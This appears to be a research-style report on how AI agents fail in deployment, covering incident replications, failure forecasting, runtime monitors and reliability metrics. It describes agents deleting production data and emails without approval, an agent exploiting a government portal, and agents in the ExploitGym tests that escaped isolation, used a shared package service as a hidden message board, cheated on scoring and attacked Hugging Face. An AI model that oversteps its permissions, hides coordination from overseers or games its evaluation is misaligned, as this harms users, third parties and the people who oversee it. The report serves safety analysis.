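But the real agent seems to have got in differently. OpenAI told the Australian agency responsible for Medicare by email that the model had made the server carry out instructions sent through its public reporting interface, "without a private account or password", according to Information Age. The replication therefore shows what agents do with a saved sign-in, but doesn't test the reported cause of the breach. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, while iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* reports that it had.

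A company can audit its own browsers for saved sign-ins, but OpenAI was unlikely to know about a flaw in a government server. It could have listed conditions on its own side, such as a model without the usual safeguards, open access to the internet, and questions that public data might not answer. The server's owners had a different clue, because the portal was a dated legacy system, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The responsible minister asked for its data to move to a better-protected platform only after the breach.

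### What could an auditor have listed beforehand?

Some hazards were visible well before they caused harm. In February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost the production systems of DataTalks.Club, a platform for online courses, while Claude Code was helping him with another website. Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a small set-up mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev's account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, describes a longer chain of decisions.

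Grigorev managed both projects with one set-up of Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources and records them in a state file. Claude had advised him to keep the projects separate, but sharing the set-up saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing systems and began to build duplicates. Grigorev stopped it and asked Claude to delete only the duplicates.

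Meanwhile Grigorev copied over his old Terraform folder. Claude unpacked it, which replaced the current state file with an older one that listed the production systems. Claude then proposed a "terraform destroy" command as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates, and Grigorev let it run. The command deleted the production database and its automatic backups. Amazon Web Services found a hidden copy and restored the data a day later.

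An auditor could have found the shared set-up, the state file kept on one computer, the lack of deletion protection and the backups that would disappear with the database. Grigorev later fixed all of these except the shared set-up, and no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. Claude's advice shows that someone could have recognised at least one hazard without hindsight. It would have been much harder to predict that an agent would unpack an old archive at the wrong moment.

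An instruction can also disappear during a run. Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox but deleted more than 200 emails when she connected it to her main one. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* reports only an attempted deletion. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* gives Yue's explanation that the larger inbox triggered compaction, a shortening of the agent's history, which removed her instruction.

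Good results on the test inbox were weak evidence about the larger one because the failure depended on the length of the history. An auditor could have compared the size of the real inbox with the point where compaction starts, then checked whether the instruction survived compaction.

The table sets these warning signs beside the results for current models.

| Hazard | How to find it before a run | Incident | Result in the replications |
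|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and the live site share a database | Compare their connection settings | Replit | Harm in about half of runs overall, but none in 66 with GPT-5.6-luna |
| Credentials reach beyond the task | List everything each one can change | DataTalks.Club | Not tested separately; harm in 29–44% of runs where nothing checked a high-impact action |
| A command can delete data and its backups | Check deletion protection and try restoring a backup | DataTalks.Club | No harm in 12 runs of a Terraform version with GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
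| A long history pushes out an instruction | Find the compaction limit and test beyond it | OpenClaw | No harm in 33 runs with GPT-5.6-luna |

Each hazard was possible to find, but its presence is weak evidence that a given model will cause harm. The zeros don't prove that the original explanations were wrong, because the replications may lack some of the earlier conversation that led to the harmful step. A checklist of these hazards would also flag many deployments that never have an incident, since most coding agents can probably run some command that is hard to undo. Wang and colleagues didn't count how many deployments have these hazards but no incident, so no one can calculate the checklist's false-alarm rate from their results.

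A checklist can also miss a hazard that affects nearly every agent. Apple's iCloud can store a file's contents online and leave an empty placeholder on the computer. In one reported incident, Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office tasks, copied these placeholders while reorganising a user's documents and then deleted the originals.

GPT-5.6-luna caused this harm again in 28 of 30 later runs. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused it every time, in the researchers' harness and in the commercial products Codex CLI and Claude Code. In those two products, the same models caused no harm in nine other replications of destructive actions, including the Replit case, where they stopped to ask for permission. Few auditors would have listed cloud placeholders as a hazard before the first report, though anyone can check for them now. Claude Sonnet 5.5 no longer caused this harm when Wang and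 colleagues tested it.

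## How well can failure be forecast before or during a run?

A forecast made before a run lets a company choose another model, repair the environment or give the task to a person. A forecast made during the run can also use what the agent has done so far, but it leaves less time to act.

### Ability minus difficulty

Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing. It gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, and infers both from the record of who answered what correctly. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, applied it to coding agents and split an agent's ability into one part for the model and one for the harness:

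P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*m* + *h* − *d*))

where *m* is the model's ability, *h* is the harness's ability and *d* is the task's difficulty.

Suppose a model with an ability of 1.5 works in a harness with an ability of 0.3 on a bug with a difficulty of 1.0. Adding the two abilities and subtracting the difficulty gives 0.8, which corresponds to a 69% chance of success. A harness with an ability of 0.8 would raise the chance to 79%. On a bug with a difficulty of 3.0, the same change would raise it from 23% to 33%. In both cases, the better harness multiplies the odds of success by 1.65.

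Standard IRT can estimate difficulty only for tasks that agents have already attempted. For new tasks, Ge and colleagues had a language model rate each task on 15 features, such as how much specialised knowledge it needs and how easily someone could verify the result. They then fitted a linear formula that estimates difficulty from these ratings and from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content.

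The table gives the AUC of their forecasts. The baseline uses only an average success rate, such as the agent's own average when the task is new. The oracle is an IRT model fitted to all the results, including those being predicted, so its AUC is the best such a formula could reach.

| What was new | Benchmark | Baseline | Forecast | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
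| Tasks | SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| Tasks | GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |
| Agents | SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| Agents | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| Whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.674 | 0.913 |
| Whole benchmark | GSO | 0.637 | 0.719 | 0.912 |

For new agents, the forecast closes at least 80% of the gap between the baseline and the oracle. But a "new agent" here is a new pairing of a model and a harness that the researchers had each seen in other pairings. The method has nothing to offer for a newly released model, which is when a deployer would most want a forecast. For new tasks it closes between 30% and 54% of the gap, and for a whole new benchmark about 30%. (On new benchmarks, the ratings alone did slightly better than the combination, with AUCs of 0.696 and 0.743.)

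The ratings behind these figures draw on the benchmark's tests and reference solution, but in a real deployment there wouldn't be a reference solution for a bug that hasn't been fixed yet. Leaving out the reference solution lowered the AUC of the ratings by 0.046 on GSO and by 0.012 or less on the other three benchmarks.

The state of the repository, the code the agent will work in, is the rated material closest to context. Leaving it out lowered the AUC by 0.018 on SWE-bench Pro and by at most 0.005 elsewhere. That contribution is surprisingly small, but contexts probably differ much less in these tests than in real deployments, because benchmark designers try to give every agent working tools and adequate information.

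A deployer can improve a forecast for a new pairing by running a few well-chosen tasks. Ge and colleagues held out 30 pairings and predicted each one's ability from its parts. The average error was 0.79, enough to turn a true 50% chance of success into a forecast of 31% or 69%. Estimating ability from scratch with the same accuracy took about ten runs on randomly chosen tasks. After about 40 tasks, the starting forecast no longer made a difference.

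### Does a harness help every model equally?

Because the formula adds the two abilities, it implies that a harness that improves one model's odds of success improves every model's odds by the same factor. Ge and colleagues found that splitting ability this way predicted held-out results only slightly less accurately than giving each agent a single ability of its own, and they detected no loss of accuracy on Terminal-Bench.

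There is also contrary evidence from SafeActBench, where four models did better in their makers' harnesses than in the shared one, while GLM-5.2 did worse. That result doesn't refute the formula, because each maker's harness is a different program. GLM-5.2's may be weaker than the shared one, which the formula can represent by giving that harness a lower ability. A decisive test would run several models in the same two harnesses and check whether the better harness for one model is the worse harness for another.

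Ge and colleagues expect the additive form to hold less well as developers train models alongside specialised harnesses. The forecast will therefore probably be less reliable when such a model is used outside its usual harness. The formula also predicts only success or failure, so it can't distinguish an agent that will report a problem from one that will make up an answer.

### Rating what a task demands

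An IRT difficulty estimate depends on which agents took the test. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a method that rates tasks on fixed scales instead. As *Scales++* (2025) summarises it, the method has 18 rubrics for abilities such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. GPT-4o reads a task and rates how much it demands of each ability, from 0 to 5. A model's results on rated tasks then determine its ability level on each scale.

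A separate program called an assessor takes a new task's demand levels and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess, and predicts whether the model will succeed. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* claims high predictive power even for tasks from unfamiliar benchmarks. The scales can also help explain a forecast, for example by showing whether a model is likely to fail a medical question because it lacks the knowledge or because it reasons badly.

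Some of the scales seem relevant to agents, including those for identifying relevant information and recognising the limits of one's knowledge. But the ratings come from the task's text, so a refund request would get the same ratings whether the shop's records were current or a day old. A deployer would have to rate the tools and data separately.

### Task length

The time a task takes a skilled person is a simpler measure of difficulty. Ge and colleagues cite a study by Liu, Gala and others, *Bridge* (2026), which found that IRT difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human completion time. If so, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

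P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*T*)^*b*)

where *T* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time and *b* sets how steeply success falls. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, calls *T* the 50% time horizon.

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested a different, constant-hazard curve. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of human working time. The chance of success is then 2^(−*t*/*T*). The table compares the two curves, with *b* set to 1.

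| Length of the task | Logistic curve | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of *T* | 80% | 84% |
| *T* | 50% | 50% |
| 4 × *T* | 20% | 6% |
| 10 × *T* | 9% | 0.1% |

The curves are nearly the same for short tasks, so it is very hard to distinguish them using ordinary test results. They differ by a factor of almost 100 on tasks ten times as long as the horizon. For the strongest agents, no one can currently measure performance on tasks that long. METR said in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

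Forecasts based on task length also leave out the deployment context, but the constant-hazard interpretation suggests how the two might combine. If an unreliable tool doubled the hazard, success would fall from 50% to 25% on one task, but only from 84% to 71% on a task a quarter as long. Injecting the same fault into tasks of different lengths would test the prediction that it lowers success more on longer tasks.

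### What other attempts reveal

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared several sources of information for forecasting failure, using 6,727 runs from LiveClawBench, a benchmark with tasks in ten domains. None of these methods did as well as trying the task. Forecasting the overall failure rate for every run would give a Brier score of about 0.24. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the forecast probabilities, so lower is better.

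| Information used | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 17 models is running | 0.568 | – |
| Domain and the designers' difficulty tier | 0.826 | – |
| The whole trajectory of the run | 0.726 | 0.211 |
| The same model's other attempts at the task | 0.894 | 0.103 |
| Other attempts and the trajectory | 0.923 | 0.103 |

The results of other attempts at the same task gave a better forecast than reading the entire trajectory, even with only about two other attempts per run. Adding the trajectory to those results improved the ranking a little but left the Brier score almost unchanged. On τ²-bench, which tests customer-service agents, forecasts based on three other attempts had a median AUC of 0.855.

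The designers' difficulty labels also predicted failure well. The failure rate rose from 31% in the easiest tier to 71% in the middle tier and 96% in the hardest. Someone who understands the tasks can therefore forecast much of the failure rate without running anything.

Deployers seldom have earlier attempts at the same request, but for valuable or dangerous tasks it may be worth making a few attempts in a copy of the environment first. The repeat tests of rebuilt incidents also support this.

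### Predicting a failure and finding its cause

During a run, a monitor can update the forecast using the steps the agent has taken so far. It cannot see what happens next, so it must allow for the agent recovering from a mistake. Locating the faulty step in a failed run is a different task, because the outcome and the later steps are already known. A high score on that task is therefore no evidence that a system can predict failure.

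However, the two tasks can help each other. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) finds the first critical error that the agent never corrected in finished runs, then trains a monitor to treat the steps before that error as sound and those after it as part of a failure. Without such labels, a monitor would learn to treat even the sound early steps of a failed run as a sign of trouble.

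### Asking the agent how confident it is

The agent's stated confidence is an easy signal to collect. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models answer difficult research questions from three benchmarks by searching the web. At every step, the agent had to state its confidence from 0 to 100.

At the end of a run, the model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal averaged above 0.60, and even at the 90% mark all were below 0.70. Signals based on the probabilities the model assigned to its words did worse than stated confidence, and combining the signals didn't help.

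Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to path switching, in which an agent gives up one line of search for another. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches as it tried combinations of clues that it later abandoned, then rose to 95% once it found the right man.

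Agents switched paths in 87% of runs on BrowseComp, the benchmark with the longest runs, averaging 8.5 switches per run. Before the last switch, the correlation between confidence and success stayed below 0.15. Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. A monitor can't use this pattern directly, because it can't identify the last switch while the run is still going.

Even the weak early AUC may overstate how well the method predicts failure, because it compares runs on different questions and the halfway mark depends on the run's final length.

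Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and starting again if its final confidence is low, which worked better in their experiments than intervening midway. This suits a research question, where a wrong answer does no harm until somebody uses it, but not a task where the agent may have already paid a refund or deleted a file by the time it finishes.

### Recognising the run or recognising the task

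Published AUCs for monitors are often between 0.85 and 0.94, but they are usually calculated across different tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also measured several monitors' AUCs within individual tasks, where recognising a hard task doesn't help.

Most of the signal disappeared when runs of the same task were compared. The monitor EarlyEval had an AUC of up to 0.72 across tasks before the agent had done anything, so that signal can only have come from the task. Within tasks, its AUC was between 0.49 and 0.52 after one step, and below 0.58 even at the end of the run. A rebuilt version of Automata, another published monitor, had a within-task AUC of 0.507 after one turn.

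The researchers also tested whether the internal activations of two open models held information about failure that their behaviour didn't show. The average within-task AUCs were 0.509 and 0.513, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. *Doomed from the Start* (2026), by contrast, reports that activations predict eventual failure before behaviour becomes comparably informative. The results may differ because the studies used different agents and tasks, or because activations can reveal the task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues could use an agent's activations to identify which repository it was working in, with an AUC of up to 1.00.

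Early monitoring has some value for some models. In runs by three Llama 3 models, the within-task AUC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. In runs by a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder, it stayed near 0.50 for the first 20 turns. Across the 17 models in LiveClawBench, the weakest agent's failures were quite predictable (0.832), but those of the two strongest agents were not (0.444 and 0.490). These models differ in more than ability, but the pattern suggests that failures will become harder to predict as agents improve.

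Forecasting failure early in a run may be difficult partly because the fatal error hasn't happened yet. Suppose that half of all runs fail, that each failure comes from a single error the agent can't undo, and that the hazard is constant. After a quarter of the run, only 32% of the runs that will fail contain their error. A perfect detector of errors already made would then have an AUC of 0.66, rising to 0.79 at halfway. To do better, a monitor would need information about something that makes a later error likely, such as a tool that returns truncated data but hasn't been called yet. A deployer may know this from the context even when the trajectory shows no sign of it. The first-search predictor described earlier worked in a similar way, and stopped being predictive when every run began with a bad result.

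### Lead time and false alarms

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures whether warnings come early enough and how often they are wrong, neither of which AUC shows. Its monitor turns each step into a structured record of the action, the tool, the result and any error. A small neural network reads these records in order and estimates the risk that the run will fail, either within a chosen number of steps or at any later point. Its only training labels are whether past runs succeeded, so nobody has to label individual steps.

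In one run, a customer-service agent tried to restore picture messaging on a phone. It called a tool that didn't exist and repeated earlier repairs, but left the phone on a 2G network. PrefixGuard raised its first alert at step 13, and the run failed at step 20. In a successful run of the same task, the agent checked the network mode and fixed it.

Huang and colleagues set their monitor's alarm threshold so that about 10% of successful runs would trigger a false alarm. Averaged over warning horizons, the monitor caught 56.1% to 93.0% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. Its average lead, apparently measured as the share of the run remaining, was 0.15 to 0.39, compared with 0.03 to 0.12 for older methods. Some older methods also caught most failures, but only just before the end of the run. With a longer horizon, the monitor warned earlier but sometimes caught fewer failures.

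The 10% false-alarm rate is a target, and the actual rate can differ on new runs. If it holds in the earlier example, where 550 of 10,000 deployments fail, the monitor would raise 945 false alarms. It would catch about 512 failures at the best of these detection rates and 309 at the worst, so between 65% and 75% of its alarms would be false. PrefixGuard's data also come from many tasks and 39 models, so some of its alarms may reflect a hard task or a weak model rather than a run going wrong.

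*TRACER* (2026) reports AUCs for predicting failed dialogues that are 4.7% to 37.1% higher than the strongest alternative's. To test early warning, it recorded when its risk score first crossed a threshold in each failed run. A monitor that raised an alarm at the start of every run would get a perfect result on this measure, so a deployer also needs to know how often the score crosses the threshold in successful runs.

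### When is a warning worth acting on?

Stopping a run that would have succeeded wastes work. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used recorded runs to simulate an agent that had to solve as many of 250 coding tasks as possible on a fixed budget. When the agent stopped runs that a monitor predicted would fail, it did no better than when it tried the tasks in turn. Choosing tasks by their estimated chance of success relative to cost solved 17 to 49 more tasks than early stopping, and adding the monitor to that strategy brought no improvement.

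In simulations of better monitors, early stopping helped only when the within-task AUC reached about 0.84 with a large budget or 0.93 with a smaller one. Real monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55 early in a run. The same paper describes a more favourable result from FailFast–RestartSmart, a system that saved 15% to 20% of tokens at a 5% false-positive rate. Unlike the simulated monitors, it raises no alarms during the first 20 steps and also learns from whether the code is passing more tests.

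These thresholds apply to saving computation. Preventing harm requires different ones because the costs differ. If a wrong deletion would cost £10,000 and asking a person to confirm it costs £5, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds one in 2,000. A weak monitor could be useful here, but so could asking before every deletion. Calibration matters more than ranking in this case, because the decision depends on whether the probability of a mistake is above one in 2,000.

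Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends more monitoring when the stakes are high, when actions are hard to reverse and when the agent has wide freedom to choose tools or keep memories. All three factors are known before a run, so a deployer can use them to decide how much to monitor without being able to forecast which runs will fail. The paper also warns that poorly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm the people who have to respond.

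### A kind of failure that the forecasts don't cover

The methods so far learn from outcomes defined in advance, such as whether the agent solved the task, so they may be of little use when an agent does something nobody thought to include. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks, with each agent supposedly isolated from the internet and from other agents. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The attacking agents seem mainly to have been looking for information about how the test scored their answers.

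A forecast of task success would have correctly predicted failure on most of the tasks behind the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved before. METR found that many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the benchmark.

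But the forecast would have predicted only that the agents would fail to solve their tasks, which is harmless. It had no category for what they did instead. Most agents had worked out the correct answer by cheating, and OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they got it, so a monitor trained on the test's scores could have learned to treat such runs as successes.

Forecasts for single runs also assume that runs don't affect each other. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had found the board. They shared discoveries and assigned each other work, so each new participant changed what the others could do. Adding up 1,200 separate probabilities would leave out these interactions.

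### What the set-up revealed beforehand

The set-up had several features that OpenAI could have listed before the tests restarted in July.

| Feature | Where it was visible | Connection with the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that no model had solved | Past results | 93% of the tasks discussed on the board |
| Very large reasoning budgets | Test settings | Agents that reasoned more were more likely to use the board |
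| Usual safeguards switched off | Test settings | A later test found that the public product's harness and system prompt can cut attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold |
| A software package service shared by agents meant to be isolated | Network design | Agents left messages there and used it to reach the internet |

The third row is the closest to a controlled comparison, although OpenAI designed the test after the incident and changed the harness and the prompt together. For the other rows, OpenAI has reported only associations, so the separate effect of each feature is unclear. For example, agents with impossible tasks may also have reasoned for longer.

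OpenAI had also received direct warnings. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a training run on 8 May in which an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files but had no internet access to open them. OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to get out through the package service and failed. Later that month, agents began leaving each other notes in the package service and reached the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this activity.

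On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents using the service as a message board, but decided the test didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents this as one of several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but the agents had a new message board the next day.

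By late June, agents had already misused the service in the same set-up, so predicting that they would do it again required no statistical model. But OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its importance.

It would have been harder to foresee in early May, before any agent had left a note. A general pattern that OpenAI found when it later reviewed its training runs might have helped. Agents were especially likely to probe their environment when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. A deployer relying on experiments on tool faults would expect an agent in that situation to fabricate a result or fail honestly, not to break in to fetch the missing file.

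Probably no one could have forecast some of the details. The agents used software flaws that the makers didn't know about. Few people would have named Hugging Face as the target, even though an agent in training had used a leaked Hugging Face credential in May. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages between agents.

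OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. To judge the June alert as a predictor, one would need to know how many similar alerts were not followed by an incident. A count of false alarms is also needed for OpenAI's automated reviewer, which flagged many of the dangerous actions when OpenAI later ran it on records of the incident. The account of the earlier warnings comes from OpenAI alone, since METR concentrated on the week of the attack and didn't check OpenAI's report.

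OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so the 700 attackers were at most a few percent of them. Even on the morning of the attack, the best forecast for any one agent was that it wouldn't attack. Only a forecast about the whole set of runs could have given OpenAI a reason to stop the test.

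## How should context-driven failure be tested?

Most agent benchmarks run each task once, with every tool working, and report the share of tasks the agent solved. That share doesn't show whether the agent would solve the same task again, or after a change to its tools. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve further metrics, grouped under four qualities that engineers look for in aircraft and nuclear plants: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

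Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the scores of 15 models, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, calculation and reading files. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. The study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

### Twelve ways to score an agent

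Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Quality | Metric | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference in how often two runs of a task use each type of action |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the share of steps one would have to edit to turn one run into another |
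| Consistency | Resources | Falls as cost, time and number of calls vary more between runs |
| Robustness | Faults, environment, prompt (one metric each) | Accuracy after the change ÷ ordinary accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | AUC of stated confidence |
| Predictability | Brier | 1 minus the mean squared error of stated confidence |
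| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity where it did break one |

An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task, or in none, has an outcome consistency of 1 on that task. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. An agent that consistently fails can therefore score well. In Princeton's *Benchmark: GAIA*, the weakest agent solved 12.9% of the tasks and had an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as an agent that solved 79.2%.

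Five runs also make agents look slightly more consistent than they are. If an agent's true chance of success is 50%, its expected score is 0.2 rather than 0, because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes all agree by luck. An earlier version of the formula made agents look less consistent than they are by giving 0 to every task with mixed results. The formula changed after readers spotted the mistake, so the outcome scores in the first preprint aren't comparable with the current ones.

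The robustness scores have a similar weakness, because they compare an agent only with itself. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives that model a robustness of 0.98, although it solved only 20.5% of the tasks.

Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier-based score. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety separate so that averaging doesn't hide a rare disaster. The safety score is 1 minus the chance of a violation times its average severity. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of its τ-bench tasks, with an average severity of 0.70, so its score is 1 − 0.64 × 0.70, or 0.55. GPT-4o, now an old model, judged the violations.

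### How hard did the tests push?

The study ran each task five times under ordinary conditions, then changed one thing at a time. GPT-4o reworded the tasks in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and fragments. In the environment test, software renamed fields and changed the format of dates and times. In the fault test, the software interrupted tool calls with timeouts, server errors and rate limits, and occasionally truncated data.

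On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 for handling faults, and all scored at least 0.91 for handling changes of format. Scores for handling rewording ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures well but have trouble with rephrased requests.

The fault test may have been too mild. It interrupted 20% of calls, but in the published pseudocode the same software retries each interrupted call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. A fault would reach the agent in 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 2.1%, of calls. An agent that makes ten calls would have an 81% chance of seeing no fault. Truncated data, the fault that led to most fabrication in the experiments by Kaynar and colleagues, would occur about once in 950 calls. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that agents cope with broken tools.

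### Did reliability rise with accuracy?

The table gives accuracy and overall reliability for five of the newer models, from Princeton's *Provider: Google* and Princeton's *Agent: GPT-5.5*.

| Model and release | GAIA accuracy | GAIA reliability | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 52.5% | 0.78 | 71.8% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, April 2025 | 46.7% | 0.74 | 59.0% | 0.72 |
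| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 76.2% | 0.82 | 82.1% | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 62.8% | 0.79 | 79.5% | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | 79.2% | 0.84 | 80.8% | 0.86 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of gains in capability have brought only small gains in reliability. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

Across the tracker's 15 agents, reliability rose with accuracy, with a correlation of about 0.92. The slope is shallow: an extra 10 percentage points of accuracy went with about 0.026 more reliability. Whether that increase counts as small is partly a matter of judgment, since the two measures have different scales.

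Some of the relationship between capability and reliability is built into the metrics. If an agent always claims to be 100% sure, its Brier-based score equals its accuracy, so it can become more "predictable" by solving more tasks without getting better at recognising its failures. The Brier-based score accounts for about three quarters of the rise in reliability from the weaker agents to the stronger ones. Consistency rises much less. Small models are often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

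In *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give reasons they could be wrong that progress is slow. Their choice of metrics is partly subjective, though they settled the list before running the experiments. And if the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think getting from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as getting from 90% to 99%.

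### Does the agent know when it has failed?

After each run, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence in the result from 0 to 100. Newer models, especially Claude models, give an average confidence closer to their real success rate, but using stated confidence to pick out the failed runs is harder. In Princeton's results for GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean), stated confidence missed the success rate by 27 points on average. Its AUC for separating failed runs from successful ones was 0.57, not much better than guessing.

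One way to judge these ratings is to compare them with a constant forecast, which gives every run the agent's overall success rate. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 79.2% of the GAIA tasks, so its constant forecast would have a mean squared error of 0.792 × 0.208, or 0.165. The model's own ratings had a higher error of 0.20. On GAIA, the agents' ratings did worse than the constant forecast for 12 of the 15 agents, about equally well for one and better for two. One of those two was GPT-5.5, whose ratings had an error of 0.20, compared with 0.23 for the constant forecast.

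A deployer who has measured an agent's success rate would usually do better to ignore the confidence percentages the agent states. They may still help in choosing which results to check first, since their AUC on GAIA was between 0.57 and 0.80, though those figures pool different tasks.

### A test, step by step

The reliability metrics describe an agent in general, so a deployer with a particular worry needs a narrower test. For example, an online shop might want to know whether day-old payment records lead its agent to refund customers twice.

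1. **Choose the feature and define failure.** The feature is the age of the records, and a failure is a second refund for the same charge. The shop writes both down before the first run, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results.
2. **Build a matched control.** The two versions of the test shop should differ only in whether the records update at once or at midnight. It is easy to change something else by accident. In an example that Rabanser and colleagues print, the original question asks about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, and one rewording asks about Paris. That removes a step of reasoning, so the new question is easier.
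3. **Make sure the feature can matter.** The test requests should include charges that a clerk has already refunded that morning, since day-old records do no harm otherwise.
4. **Add a condition with no tool evidence.** The search returns nothing, and the agent works from the customer's message alone. This shows whether stale records are worse than no records, as misleading search results were in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues.
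5. **Repeat the runs.** The shop runs every request several times in each condition, with the same model, harness and settings as in its live service. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero where they could. They warn that this may make agents look more reliable than they would be at ordinary settings.
6. **Let code judge the outcome where possible.** A program can count refunds in the payment ledger, whereas two language-model judges may disagree by several points. The program still needs a correct answer key. With all 50 airline tasks, including the faulty ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an accuracy of 52.8% and a predictability of 0.56. With the 26 sound tasks, the figures were 71.8% and 0.78. Wrong answer keys had made the model look much more overconfident than it was.
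7. **Hold out whole configurations when checking a forecast.** A configuration is one combination of model, harness, tools and data. If the shop wants to forecast failures in new configurations, it has to test the forecast on configurations that played no part in building it.

Testing on new configurations matters because a forecast can memorise configurations as easily as tasks. Suppose half of a company's configurations fail in 10% of runs and half in 50%, for reasons the recorded features don't capture. If the company builds a forecast from some runs of every configuration and tests it on the rest, the forecast can reach an AUC of 0.74 just by storing each configuration's failure rate. It would do no better than chance on a new configuration.

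### How many runs does a test need?

An agent that gets through 15 runs without a failure may still fail quite often. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion. When none of *n* runs fail, its upper 95% limit is

*z*² / (*n* + *z*²)

where *z* is 1.96.

| Runs without a failure | True failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 15 | 20% |
| 30 | 11% |
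| 73 | 5% |
| 381 | 1% |
| 3,838 | 0.1% |

The rebuilt Terraform incident caused no harm in 12 runs, which is compatible with a true harm rate of 24%. A shop with 1,000 refund requests a day might consider even an error rate of 0.1% too high, since it would mean about one wrong payment a day.

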